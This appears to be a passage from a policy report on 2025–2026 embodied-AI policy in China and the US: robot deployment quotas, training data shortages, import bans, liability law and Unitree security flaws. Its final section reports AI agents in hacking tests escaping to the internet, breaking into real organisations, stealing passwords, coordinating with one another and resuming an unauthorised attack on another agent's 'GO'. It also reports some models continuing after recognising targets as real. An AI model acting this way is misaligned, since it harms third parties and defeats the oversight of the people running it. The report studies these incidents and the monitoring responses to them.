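Plans were due by 30 June and final reports by 30 November. A sample entry in the campaign's official reporting form shows how specific the plans had to be. It describes a battery-pack factory where workers plug in test connectors carrying several hundred volts and risk electric arcs. Ordinary automation works poorly there because the factory makes many models in small batches. The sample proposes ten humanoid robots, which must place each plug to within half a millimetre, take no more than 15 seconds, and succeed at least 99 percent of the time.

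Even a 99 percent success rate would leave a lot of work for people. A robot that makes one connection every 15 seconds attempts 1,920 in an eight-hour shift, and about 19 of them would fail. A worker would have to deal with a failure roughly every 25 minutes on each robot, or every two and a half minutes across all ten. The robots would still keep people away from most of the high-voltage connections, which may justify using them before they save any labour.

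The form also limits padding, because officials count scenarios from different users as one if they have nearly the same name, industry and technical requirements. The minimum quotas add up to 200 workplaces from the provinces alone, while the national goal is only "more than 100" high-value scenarios, so the ministries evidently expected many of the workplaces to overlap or fail. Quality control is weaker at the testing stage, because the user may run the tests and could be a state firm that has to report good results.

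News reports disagree about the campaign's other target. Trivium China and China Daily describe a goal of deploying 10,000 robots or more by the end of 2026. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the notice's goal is the *capacity* to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand, which is easier to claim and harder to check than actual deployment. At ten robots per workplace, as in the sample, 10,000 robots would need 1,000 workplaces, five times the provinces' combined minimum. The form also accepts four-legged robots, so the robots need not all be humanoids.

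The ministries offered little money of their own. According to MIIT's explanation of the campaign, provinces and state firms are to pay through special funds and government awards, while the ministries promise successful participants favourable treatment in policies, standards and projects. To lower the cost for users, the ministries encouraged "humanoid robot as a service", in which the user leases a robot or pays according to the work it does. The owner then bears more of the loss if the robot performs badly. The ministries also encouraged local trials of robot insurance.

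The notice binds only provincial governments and state firms, and a private factory can refuse, although Caixin Global's *China targets 10000 humanoid robots in commercial use by end 2026* (2026) calls it a directive that mandates testing. Shao Hao, who directs the robotics lab at the phone maker Vivo, said in Tian's *From dance to factory floor* (2026) that the policy was meant to move the industry from demonstrations to tasks. He thought a concentrated effort could help companies settle more quickly on technology that works, but said six months is not long.

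### Why robots are short of data

Language models learned from centuries of writing that people had put online, but nobody kept comparable records of physical work. A hotel robot learning to carry the Beijing traveller's suitcase needs examples that link what a camera sees to the angle of each joint, the force of the grip and what happened next. A video of a porter shows only part of this. Simulation can provide cheap practice, but it reproduces friction, soft materials and accidents imperfectly, so developers use it alongside real data.

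CAICT compares several ways to record real data. In teleoperation, a person wears a virtual-reality headset or moves a control arm, and the robot copies the movements while its sensors record them. The data fit that robot exactly, but each hour of data takes an hour of someone's time. Head-worn cameras are much cheaper, and the retailer JD.com has given them to residents of Suqian, in Jiangsu, to wear while they do housework. But engineers must convert the recorded movements before a robot can use them, because a human hand differs from a robot's gripper. The most valuable data come from robots already at work, because they include real failures and the moments when a person had to step in. These data are also the scarcest, since few robots are in use, and the June campaign was partly an attempt to collect more of them.

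Estimates of the shortage are rough. ChinaTechNews' *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* (2026) attributes to CAICT an estimate that about 10 million hours are needed, but CAICT was repeating an outside forecast. That forecast assumes a robot model with 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A rule of thumb for language models calls for about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, or 1.1 trillion tokens in total. If a robot produces three tokens at each step and takes eight steps a second, it records 86,400 tokens an hour. Collecting the full amount would then take about 12.7 million hours, or 21,200 robots working two hours a day for 300 days.

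The arithmetic is sound, but its main assumption is that robots will learn from data at the same rate as language models. Some evidence suggests that more data helps robots. CAICT describes a model from the American company Generalist AI that was trained on over 500,000 hours of real data and averaged 99 percent success at tasks such as folding T-shirts and packing phones. Its predecessor, trained on about half as much data, did markedly worse. This doesn't establish how much data a general-purpose robot needs. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, argued in August 2025 that the industry paid too much attention to data and that model design was the bigger problem. If he is right, the 10 million figure could be far too high for a better model.

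ChinaTechNews puts the world's supply of high-quality data at 100,000 to 1 million hours, a hundredth to a tenth of the estimated need. Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* (2026) puts the gap at at least a hundredfold, the pessimistic end of that range.

### Ten million hours in 144 days

CAICT counted more than 70 training grounds running in China at the end of June 2026 and another 46 planned or under construction. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a count of just over 40 state-funded centres, about two dozen of them fully operational. The two counts may use different definitions, but construction was clearly fast. A 10,000-square-metre centre in Shijingshan, Beijing, has full-scale copies of 16 settings, according to the Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025).

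If all 116 sites each ran 100 robots that recorded for six hours a day, they would record 69,600 hours a day and reach 10 million hours in about 144 days. One hundred robots is a realistic number for a large site; *Over 100 Androids Train for Precision Tasks* (Liu, 2026) describes one in Beijing with slightly more. At 275 yuan an hour, CAICT's figure for large-scale teleoperation, the 10 million hours would cost 2.75 billion yuan, or just under $400 million, which a government could plainly afford.

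Useful data would come much more slowly. The 46 unfinished sites cannot record anything yet, and the other 70 would need about 238 days to record 10 million hours. If each robot produced only two useful hours a day, as the forecast behind that figure assumes, all 116 sites would need 431 days. Staffing is another limit. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports that each robot at Shijingshan has its own trainer. At that ratio, 11,600 robots would need 11,600 trained people on every shift.

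The larger losses come after recording. CAICT expects the training grounds already running to produce on the order of 10 million hours of data in 2026, but warns that models can't learn from everything a site can collect. Staff have to synchronise the sensors, label each movement, remove private information and discard bad recordings. A team at Alibaba found that 81 percent of the data from one type of robot arm in a public dataset failed a check of whether the commands matched the arm's movements. That was a single dataset, but if four-fifths of the training grounds' recordings were unusable, the 144 days would become 720.

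Much of the remaining data would be repetitive. Home settings at many sites concentrate on folding clothes and towels and tidying tables, because these tasks are easy to record and to show visitors. Recording the same towel being folded on the same table over and over adds hours of data but teaches the robot very little. Research that CAICT cites found that variety improves a model's ability to handle new situations more than quantity does. CAICT would like sites to record harder tasks, such as taking tangled wet laundry out of a washing machine and hanging it up.

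Companies also have trouble combining their data. Robots differ in their joints, cameras and control systems, and sites differ on where one action ends and the next begins. Robot makers treat their methods as trade secrets, so nearly all of them build their own facilities. Seven companies asked the National Data Administration for common standards and public data infrastructure, and ten days later, in September 2026, the agency promised to write standards. A standard for judging dataset quality already exists, and MIIT's standards committee is working on a five-star rating for training grounds.

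The grounds' finances are also weak. CAICT calculates that a 50-million-yuan site selling all of its 100,000 hours a year would still need more than three years to recover the investment. It suggests that new sites rely at first on subsidies, study tours and performances. If the June campaign succeeds, robots in ordinary workplaces will produce better data as a by-product, and CAICT expects grounds that only sell data to lose their advantage.

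### The bubble warning and the industry's reply

Beijing had already expressed concern publicly about building too much. On 27 November 2025 Li Chao, a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said that China had more than 150 makers of humanoid robots, over half of them start-ups or entrants from other industries. She warned of a bubble and said that near-identical products could flood the market and squeeze out research. The NDRC promised rules for entering and leaving the market, and more sharing of technology and training facilities. The warning carried weight because the NDRC was also promoting the industry, including through its venture fund.

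Competition between local governments helps explain why China has so many robot makers. Eighteen provincial-level governments issued more than 40 policy documents supporting training grounds between 2024 and June 2026. Each wants its own robot companies, so a firm with an ordinary product can often find a district willing to support it. This can make sense for one city but leave the country with too many similar companies. The training grounds also duplicate one another, with many copies of the same living room.

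The hard part has been finding enough buyers, according to the Associated Press' *China can build humanoids at scale* (June 2026). ChinaTechNews reported that only 23 percent of the Chinese enterprises in a 2026 survey were satisfied with the robots on offer. In March 2025, the prominent investor Zhu Xiaohu said his fund was selling its stakes in humanoid companies because he could not see who the customers would be.

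The industry replies that robots need practice before they can find a mass market. Start-ups are moving quickly into factories and shops to get it, and the seven companies that met the data agency wanted the state to build more shared infrastructure. Trivium China, which is outside the industry, makes the related argument that humanoid makers could follow China's electric carmakers, which used early state support to build a lead over foreign competitors.

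This is a good answer to the complaint that today's robots sell badly, since sales of a product that barely works are a poor guide to demand for one that works well. But it does little to address the NDRC's concern about having 150 companies make much the same product. The electric car industry supports both sides, having produced world-leading companies but also many failures and a price war that Chinese authorities were still trying to stop in 2025.

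The June campaign could ease or worsen the problem. Tests in real workplaces would let buyers tell good robots from bad ones, and the notice calls for "exit channels" when a fast-changing application doesn't work out. But a state firm that leases robots to fill its quota also keeps a weak maker in business. Outsiders would need to know how many users renewed their leases after the quota stopped applying to tell which effect the campaign was having.

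### American policy: import controls and private money

The United States has no agency like SASAC that can tell a group of large companies to try out robots. In March 2025, American companies including Tesla and Boston Dynamics asked Congress for a national robotics strategy and a federal office to run it. That December, Politico reported that the Trump administration was considering an executive order on robotics. The administration's most forceful measures in 2026 concerned imports.

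On 28 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that use radio, added foreign-made walking robots to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The ban covers new robots with two or four legs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad*, which notes that most humanoids sold in the United States come from abroad, particularly China. The official reasons mainly concerned cybersecurity, but Alper and Shepardson (2026), in *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots*, report that the administration also wanted to bring the industry back to the United States. For Chinese makers with too few buyers, the ban closes a large potential market and makes them more dependent on customers at home.

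The second measure covers many more machines. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating imports of robots and industrial machinery under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. On 28 October 2026 President Trump accepted that these imports threaten it. He imposed no tariffs but told officials to negotiate with trading partners and report within 180 days, by late April 2027. If the talks fail, his options include tariffs, quotas, fees and a programme to encourage investment in American production, according to *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says* (Stan, 2026).

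Tariffs would be awkward because the United States relies on imports for most types of robots and their parts. American factories installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025, and a tariff would make these robots more expensive for the manufacturers the administration wants to help. According to a Taiwanese summary of trade media coverage, Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the components firm Novanta, said he worried most about the shortage of American-made sensors, actuators (the motors that move joints) and precision gears. A tariff on those parts would raise costs for American robot makers too. An executive at Boston Dynamics nevertheless took the decision as a strong sign that the government would support a domestic supply chain.

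Private investors pay for most of the American effort. Figure AI, a Californian humanoid maker, raised more than $1 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion. American companies also collect their own data. CAICT reports that Tesla pays workers to wear cameras in its Californian factory, that Apptronik has built a training park in Texas, and that Sunday Robotics has sent recording gloves to more than 2,000 people, who have captured about 10 million episodes of housework. If Generalist AI's 500,000 hours of data meet CAICT's standard, they amount to at least half of the high-quality data that CAICT thinks exists anywhere. A single well-funded company can evidently gather data on a scale that China is trying to reach with dozens of sites, though it has no reason to share that data with a competitor.

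CSET's *China's Embodied AI* recommends that the United States monitor Chinese progress more closely, test Chinese claims and consider approaches to general AI beyond ever-larger language models. The two countries still depend on each other. The American robot supply chain lacks parts that China makes in large quantities, and MERICS points out that China's humanoid makers rely on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia.

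## Robot safety, liability and security rules, 2025 to 2026

Three university students died on 29 March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed in assisted-driving mode on a motorway in Anhui province. Xiaomi said the car was travelling at 116 km/h when it detected an obstacle at some roadworks and warned the driver. The driver took over and braked, but the car hit a concrete barrier a few seconds later at about 97 km/h. The crash made regulators more cautious about self-driving cars, a kind of embodied AI that already carried passengers.

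In assisted driving (Level 2), the car steers and brakes, but the driver must always watch the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as a traffic jam, and drivers may look away until the car signals them to take over. Chinese carmakers had expected the government to approve some autonomous systems in 2025 and were preparing to mass-produce cars with the necessary sensors, according to *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Regulators slowed the approvals after the crash.

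They could do so without writing a new rule, because a carmaker needs MIIT's approval before it sells a new model. In April 2025 the ministry also warned carmakers not to exaggerate their systems' abilities in advertisements. It issued the first Level 3 permits in December 2025, for two models on designated roads, so the delay lasted months. Humanoid robots do not need comparable approval for each model, so MIIT would find it harder to hold one back after a similar accident.

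Courts meanwhile kept criminal responsibility on drivers. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published five guiding cases on road safety crimes. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) explains that drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving after they switch on assisted driving. A driver may therefore have to take over within seconds from a car that has been driving well for an hour.

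### Four risks of embodied AI

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, has separate lists of risks for agents and for embodied AI. It names four risks of embodied AI, and the table adds an example of each.

| Risk | Causes that TC260 lists | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Blocked sensors, sudden changes in light, jamming, false signals, images designed to fool a model | A delivery robot takes a sunlit glass door for an open passage |
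| Physical action | A model's hallucinations, recognition errors, faulty control software, broken hardware | A factory robot closes its gripper on a worker's hand |
| Contact with people | Human-like design, crossing of bodily boundaries, emotional dependence, unclear responsibility | A care robot keeps lifting a patient who has asked it to stop |
| Groups of robots | One robot's failure, flawed coordination protocols, unexpected group behaviour, an intruder on the network | One warehouse robot reports a false position and the others collide or block the exits |

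The group risk differs most from the dangers of older machines. A worn bearing usually disables one robot, but robots that share software can all make the same mistake on the same day, and robots that share a network can pass faults to each other. TC260 warns that one robot's failure can spread to the whole system.

The Xiaomi crash does not fit neatly into the list. According to the company, the car detected the roadworks, and the danger came from handing control to a person with so little time left. TC260's description of contact with people focuses on companionship and care and does not mention hurried handovers. Such handovers will also matter for robots whose makers rely on a remote operator to step in when the machine gets stuck.

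Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the separate lists in a state television interview. In the transcript, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen argues that the actions of AI systems now extend from cyberspace into the physical world. The framework is not binding, but Wen expects regulators to assess companies against it.

### A hundred standards for humanoid robots

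MIIT wants much more detailed rules for humanoids. In August 2026 it released a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, and took public comments from 25 August to 23 September. More than 200 companies are supposed to promote and apply the standards, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). China had more than 400 humanoid models by July, over half the world's total, and their makers lacked common terms, interfaces and tests.

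The draft covers safety governance, along with testing, key technologies, platforms and uses. MIIT also wants standards on ethics and on assessing robots' social impact. Two of the more technical proposals could also help with safety. A common scale for grading robots' abilities would let a shop owner check whether a machine is fit to work among customers. Unique identifiers would help investigators trace a robot after an accident and help its maker find others with the same fault.

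Xinhua does not identify any of the planned standards as mandatory. Under China's Standardization Law, only national standards can be mandatory, and only for purposes such as protecting health, property, personal safety or national security. Standards on terminology, interfaces and grading will therefore probably be voluntary. The standards most likely to be mandatory are limits on how hard a robot may press against a person, requirements for an emergency stop, and rules on battery fires.

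A voluntary standard can still have legal effects. A buyer can write it into a contract, and a city can make it a condition of a subsidy. China's Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger and also treats a product as defective if it fails a national or industry safety standard. A robot maker that ignored a standard on contact force would therefore be in a weak position in court, even if no regulator had required it to comply.

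The June campaign's deployment goal is set for the end of 2026, up to two years before the standards are due, and much will depend on the courts in the meantime.

### What the Supreme People's Court decided

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court released an Opinion on AI disputes, with 24 articles. According to the court's announcement, Articles 3 to 11 cover liability for harm, including rules on generative AI, defective AI products and accidents involving self-driving cars. Like the ministries' opinions, the Opinion creates no new law, as the lawyer Zhao points out in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

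Chinese law has three kinds of liability for harm:

- Under ordinary fault liability, the injured person normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault.
- Under presumed fault, the defendant has to prove that it was not at fault.
- Under no-fault liability, also called strict liability, the defendant can have to pay even if it took every reasonable care.

Article 3 of the Opinion applies ordinary fault liability to AI unless a statute provides otherwise. To decide whether a developer, provider or user was at fault, judges consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how serious the risk was, and whether the defendant could have foreseen and prevented the harm.

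#### Software: fault liability

A Hangzhou case shows how the fault rule works for a chatbot. In June 2025 a user asked about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. The chatbot said repeatedly that the address was correct, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued, and lost in January 2026, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. The court considered strict product liability but applied the fault rule instead. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* explains that the court also found the user could not reasonably rely on the chatbot's promise as a commitment by the company.

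The Opinion extends this approach nationwide. In an official commentary, the Supreme People's Court reports that the drafters considered harm from generative AI very similar to older kinds of online harm, so they borrowed a rule from internet law. If a chatbot defames someone and that person notifies the provider, the provider becomes liable unless it acts promptly to stop the harmful output.

The case for fault liability is that no provider can check millions of answers before users see them, and making providers pay for every false sentence could drive many of them out of the market. But it disadvantages people who suffer harm, because they cannot see inside the model to prove that its developer was careless. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, recalled that the main worry during drafting was that rules would hold back the industry. The court's adjudication committee,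 however, wanted judges to restrain developers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety.

#### Physical products: strict liability for defects

A different rule applies to AI products with a physical body, such as self-driving cars. They fall under product liability because they can directly injure people and damage property, according to Sun Haoliang, a law professor who analysed the Supreme People's Court's text for the newspaper Legal Daily. The same reasoning covers humanoid robots. Under the Civil Code, a maker must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if the maker was not careless.

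This rule is older than the Opinion, but the court added guidance on how to recognise a defect in an AI product. Judges should consider what the product is for, how far it can learn by itself, and how much control the user has over it. The injured person still has to prove the defect, which can be hard if the robot moved strangely only once. But a maker cannot escape liability merely by showing that it tested the robot thoroughly.

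The same language model can therefore fall under both rules. Someone injured by its bad advice in a phone app must usually prove fault, but if the model controls a robot's arm, a court can treat its error as a defect in the robot. According to the Supreme People's Court, the Opinion lets courts excuse developers from liability if they provide open-source code free of charge and disclose its functions and safety risks. That clause is in the part on intellectual property, though, so it may not cover injuries.

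#### Cars with assisted driving

The driver, maker and seller of a car with assisted driving can share liability for compensation after an accident. Shen, interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), calls this "shared responsibility between human and machine". Each pays according to its role in the accident, or equally if a court cannot separate their roles.

The February guiding cases do not contradict this, because they concern crimes and the Opinion concerns compensation. After a crash like the one in Anhui, a court could convict a surviving driver who had stopped watching the road and still make the carmaker pay part of the families' losses. Carmakers therefore have a financial reason to give drivers more warning, which they would not have under the criminal rule alone.

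### A shop robot injures a customer

Suppose a convenience store in Hangzhou uses a humanoid robot to restock its shelves. Sunlight reflecting off the wet floor interferes with the robot's cameras. The robot turns while carrying a crate of bottles, hits a customer and breaks her wrist. Her treatment and lost wages come to 60,000 yuan (about $8,500).

#### Under Chinese law

She could sue the robot's maker for a defective product, but she would have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. A robot sold for use in shops should cope with a shiny floor, which helps her case. The maker's control over the robot probably helps too, since the shop may have had little more than a stop button. The maker might reply that the robot learned an unsafe habit after the sale. The Product Quality Law excuses a maker that can show the defect did not exist when it put the product on the market,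 or that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed it. That defence would be weak here because engineers already know that reflections disrupt robots' vision, but it would be stronger if the robot had learned a movement that nobody could have predicted.

She could also sue the company that sold the robot. The Civil Code lets an injured person claim from either the maker or the seller, who settle afterwards which of them was responsible. She therefore does not need to work out which of several companies made the faulty camera or wrote the control software.

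Her claim against the shop would depend on whether it met its duty to take reasonable care to keep customers safe. The shop would probably be liable if the manual told staff to close the aisle while the robot was working and the manager ignored it, but it might not be if staff followed every instruction. If the shop leased the robot, it might also be able to blame the leasing company for poor maintenance.

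If the court found the maker 70 percent responsible and the shop 30 percent, the customer would get 42,000 yuan from the maker and 18,000 from the shop. If the court could not separate their shares, the maker and the shop would each pay 30,000. *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms* (Li, 2026) reports that a Hangzhou judge, Wang Jiangqiao, has described a similar approach, "layered liability," for robots.

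#### Under American law

If the same accident happened in California, the customer would sue under state law because, as Zhao notes, the United States has no nationwide liability standard for AI. The customer's claim against the shop would again depend on whether the shop took reasonable care.

Her claim against the maker would probably rest on strict product liability. American law recognises three main kinds of defect: manufacturing errors, dangerous designs and inadequate warnings. The wet floor points to a design defect. In many states she would have to show that a safer design was practical, such as a sensor that stops the arm when it touches someone. In California she could also win if she showed that the robot was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or if the maker failed to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

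A jury might decide the case and could award money for pain and suffering well above her medical bills. If she had stepped over a warning barrier, her award would shrink in proportion to her share of the blame. Many states also hold sellers strictly liable, which would help her if the maker was a Chinese company with no assets in the United States.

The two countries' liability laws are much more alike than their AI policies. Both hold a robot's maker liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and both judge the shop by the care it took. They differ more in access to evidence. An American lawyer can demand the robot's logs, test results and internal emails before trial, while a Chinese claimant has fewer ways to get them. Zhao advises companies to keep good technical records, because their safeguards and records could influence how a Chinese court assigns liability.

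The court's guidance should also make Chinese decisions more uniform than American ones, at least at first. American judges will work out the rules state by state, and juries can surprise companies. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user, and the verdict did not rest on a special statute on social media design. A robot maker could face the same kind of claim over its software.

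### Security flaws in Unitree robots

Someone who hacks a robot can use it to spy or as a weapon. Most published research on this danger concerns Unitree, a Hangzhou company that sells robot dogs and humanoids to many foreign laboratories. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* describes two serious flaws.

In March 2025, security researchers disclosed that the Go1, a robot dog, had a hidden connection to a cloud service in China that could give outsiders remote access. Researchers later found affected robots on the networks of MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo.

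The second flaw, UniPwn, affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot's computer. The infected robot could then attack others nearby, so the infection could spread through a warehouse without the internet. This closely matches TC260's warning about an intruder in a group of robots.

The security company Alias Robotics also reported in 2025 that a G1 in normal use sent information about its condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. Unitree responded to the year's findings in September 2025. It acknowledged security problems, wrote that it had completed most of the fixes, and promised to send them to users soon.

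The flaws are good evidence of careless security but weaker evidence of spying, since anyone who knew about UniPwn could exploit it, and companies in many countries have sold connected devices with similar mistakes. The Go1's hidden connection is more troubling because it created a route into foreign networks that the robots' owners did not know about.

American officials also worry that the Chinese government could order a Chinese robot maker to send its robots a harmful software update. Fixing every known security flaw would keep criminals out but would not remove this risk, because the robots would still accept updates from their maker.

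### American restrictions and their status

Part of this concern motivated the FCC's July ban on new foreign-made robots. The White House had convened a group of national security agencies, which concluded that hostile actors could watch Americans through foreign-made robots or "remotely commandeer the robots". According to the FCC (2026), the law then required it to add the robots to its security blacklist, the Covered List. New products on the list cannot get the authorisation that most devices with a radio need before sale.

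The definition of an "advanced robotic device" covers humanoids, robot dogs and other mobile ground robots, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law, though news reports concentrated on the first two. Humanoid Guide's *FCC humanoid robot ban blocks future foreign made models* lists industrial arms, stationary robots and robots under 4.4 pounds (2 kg) as exempt from the ban.

The ban depends on where a robot comes from, regardless of who owns its manufacturer. A robot counts as foreign unless it qualifies as a domestic product under the Buy American rules for government purchasing. In 2026 those rules generally require that a product be made in the United States and that domestic parts make up more than 65 percent of the cost of its components. The ban is meant partly to help American robot makers, but it could still cover robots that an American company assembles in Texas from mostly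 Chinese motors and gears.

Robots that the FCC authorised before the ban can stay on sale, but any new model or variant needs a new authorisation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that makers of the authorised robots may keep updating their software until at least 1 January 2029. Unitree told investors that its main existing products remained authorised but that future models might not reach the American market, according to Ma's *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (2026).

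The ban is therefore a poor remedy for the flaws that researchers found. It lets authorised models with a history of serious flaws stay on sale but bars new models with better security. It also does not block an American robot with an equally bad flaw. Allowing updates is sensible, because cutting them off would leave existing owners exposed, but updates are also the channel that officials fear China could misuse.

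The ban makes more sense as a way to keep the United States from becoming dependent on Chinese robots. China has about 85 percent of the world market for humanoids, according to *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026). Michael Robbins, who heads an American trade group for makers of uncrewed vehicles, told Congress that China was repeating the strategy it used to dominate the drone market. Chan also quotes a Morningstar analyst who expects the ban to protect American developers from cheap competition without slowing China much. Chinese analysts argue that the ban will slow American research. They have a point, since several leading American universities have used Unitree's robots.

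| Measure | Effect | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| FCC Covered List | Bars new foreign-made robots unless the Pentagon approves an exemption | In force since 28 July 2026; first waiver for an existing robot in October |
| Ban on military use | Bars the US military from using Chinese robots | Passed the House of Representatives in July 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Orders security reviews of walking robots from China and other adversaries | Subcommittee hearing in July 2026 |

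In October the FCC for the first time let a company change the hardware of a robot it had already authorised, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The company was Intel, which wanted the waiver for foreign-made factory robots, as TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports. A company that wants a full exemption for a new robot must apply to the Pentagon and commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. The production requirement has more to do with industrial policy than with the security of any particular robot.

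The US House voted in July to stop the military from using Chinese robots, according to *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026). Members of both parties introduced the broader GUARD Act in June. It would require security agencies to review humanoids and robot dogs from China and other designated adversaries, and would bar those that pose an unacceptable risk. Robots that the agencies had not reviewed within a year would automatically face restrictions (IANS, 2026, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears*).

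Within days of the subcommittee hearing that IANS reported, the FCC's ban did much of what the GUARD Act proposed. The bill would still make a difference because it names particular countries, and so would not cover a Japanese or German humanoid, and because it calls for a review of the robots themselves. It would also put the restrictions into a statute, so a later administration could not remove them by changing an agency's list. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

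## American agents escape their tests, and the response, 2026

In July 2026, two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of how well the models could hack. No person had told the agents to attack the real systems they entered. The same month, the FCC banned new foreign robots, partly for fear that hostile actors could take them over.

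### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking problems, in an environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure the most they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 problems that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up on them. They found a way onto the internet, searched for the answers, and broke into Hugging Face to get them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

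The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also used four accounts at other online services and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data. The known damage was small compared with what a criminal could have done with the same access.

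The agents' coordination was as worrying as the break-in. They were supposed to work separately, but they left one another messages, divided up the work and passed on instructions. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on a real company was unauthorised and stopped, but it continued after another agent posted "GO". Teaching agents to ask permission does little good if they accept it from other agents. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

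OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents breaking the rules by exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it, but its leaders did not know about the messages, and the tests resumed. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, but OpenAI did not notice until 19 July. Training may have contributed to the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that one training run may have rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings.

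OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but was not running it on these tests. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

### Three intrusions by Anthropic's models

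OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found six runs that led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed the break-ins.

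Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact they had access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The models did not need to break out, and they attacked real systems as if these were part of the exercise.

The three models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real:

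- Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four of its runs, its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used a security company's stolen passwords to go further into that company's network. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
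- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is fair for most of what happened, since the models had orders to attack and false information about where they were. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after it had stopped believing that information, and Anthropic itself judged that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

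Giving a model accurate information would not have been enough either. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

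### Rogue agents or loss of control?

OpenAI's agents were rogue in the usual American sense, but whether OpenAI also lost control is less clear. The models kept running on its own computers, so the company could end the episode by stopping the tests. For eleven days, however, the people who could stop them did not know anything was wrong. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that current models made loss of control possible.

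Many Chinese experts argue that people can cap an agent's access and switch it off. In July the cap failed, though the off switch worked once somebody used it. The agents collected passwords and computing power to pass a test, and some then sought access that might help the group but had little to do with their own problems. They showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake. An agent can therefore start gathering resources without any hostile goal, which is one of the steps American experts had predicted.

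In September, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang relayed an anonymous laboratory head's opinion that the escaped agents might have left instructions around the internet telling other AI systems to copy them. OpenAI did not confirm this, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI had published research showing that self-copying instructions could spread between agents in simulations, but it had seen no effect outside them.

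### Government websites and a second escape

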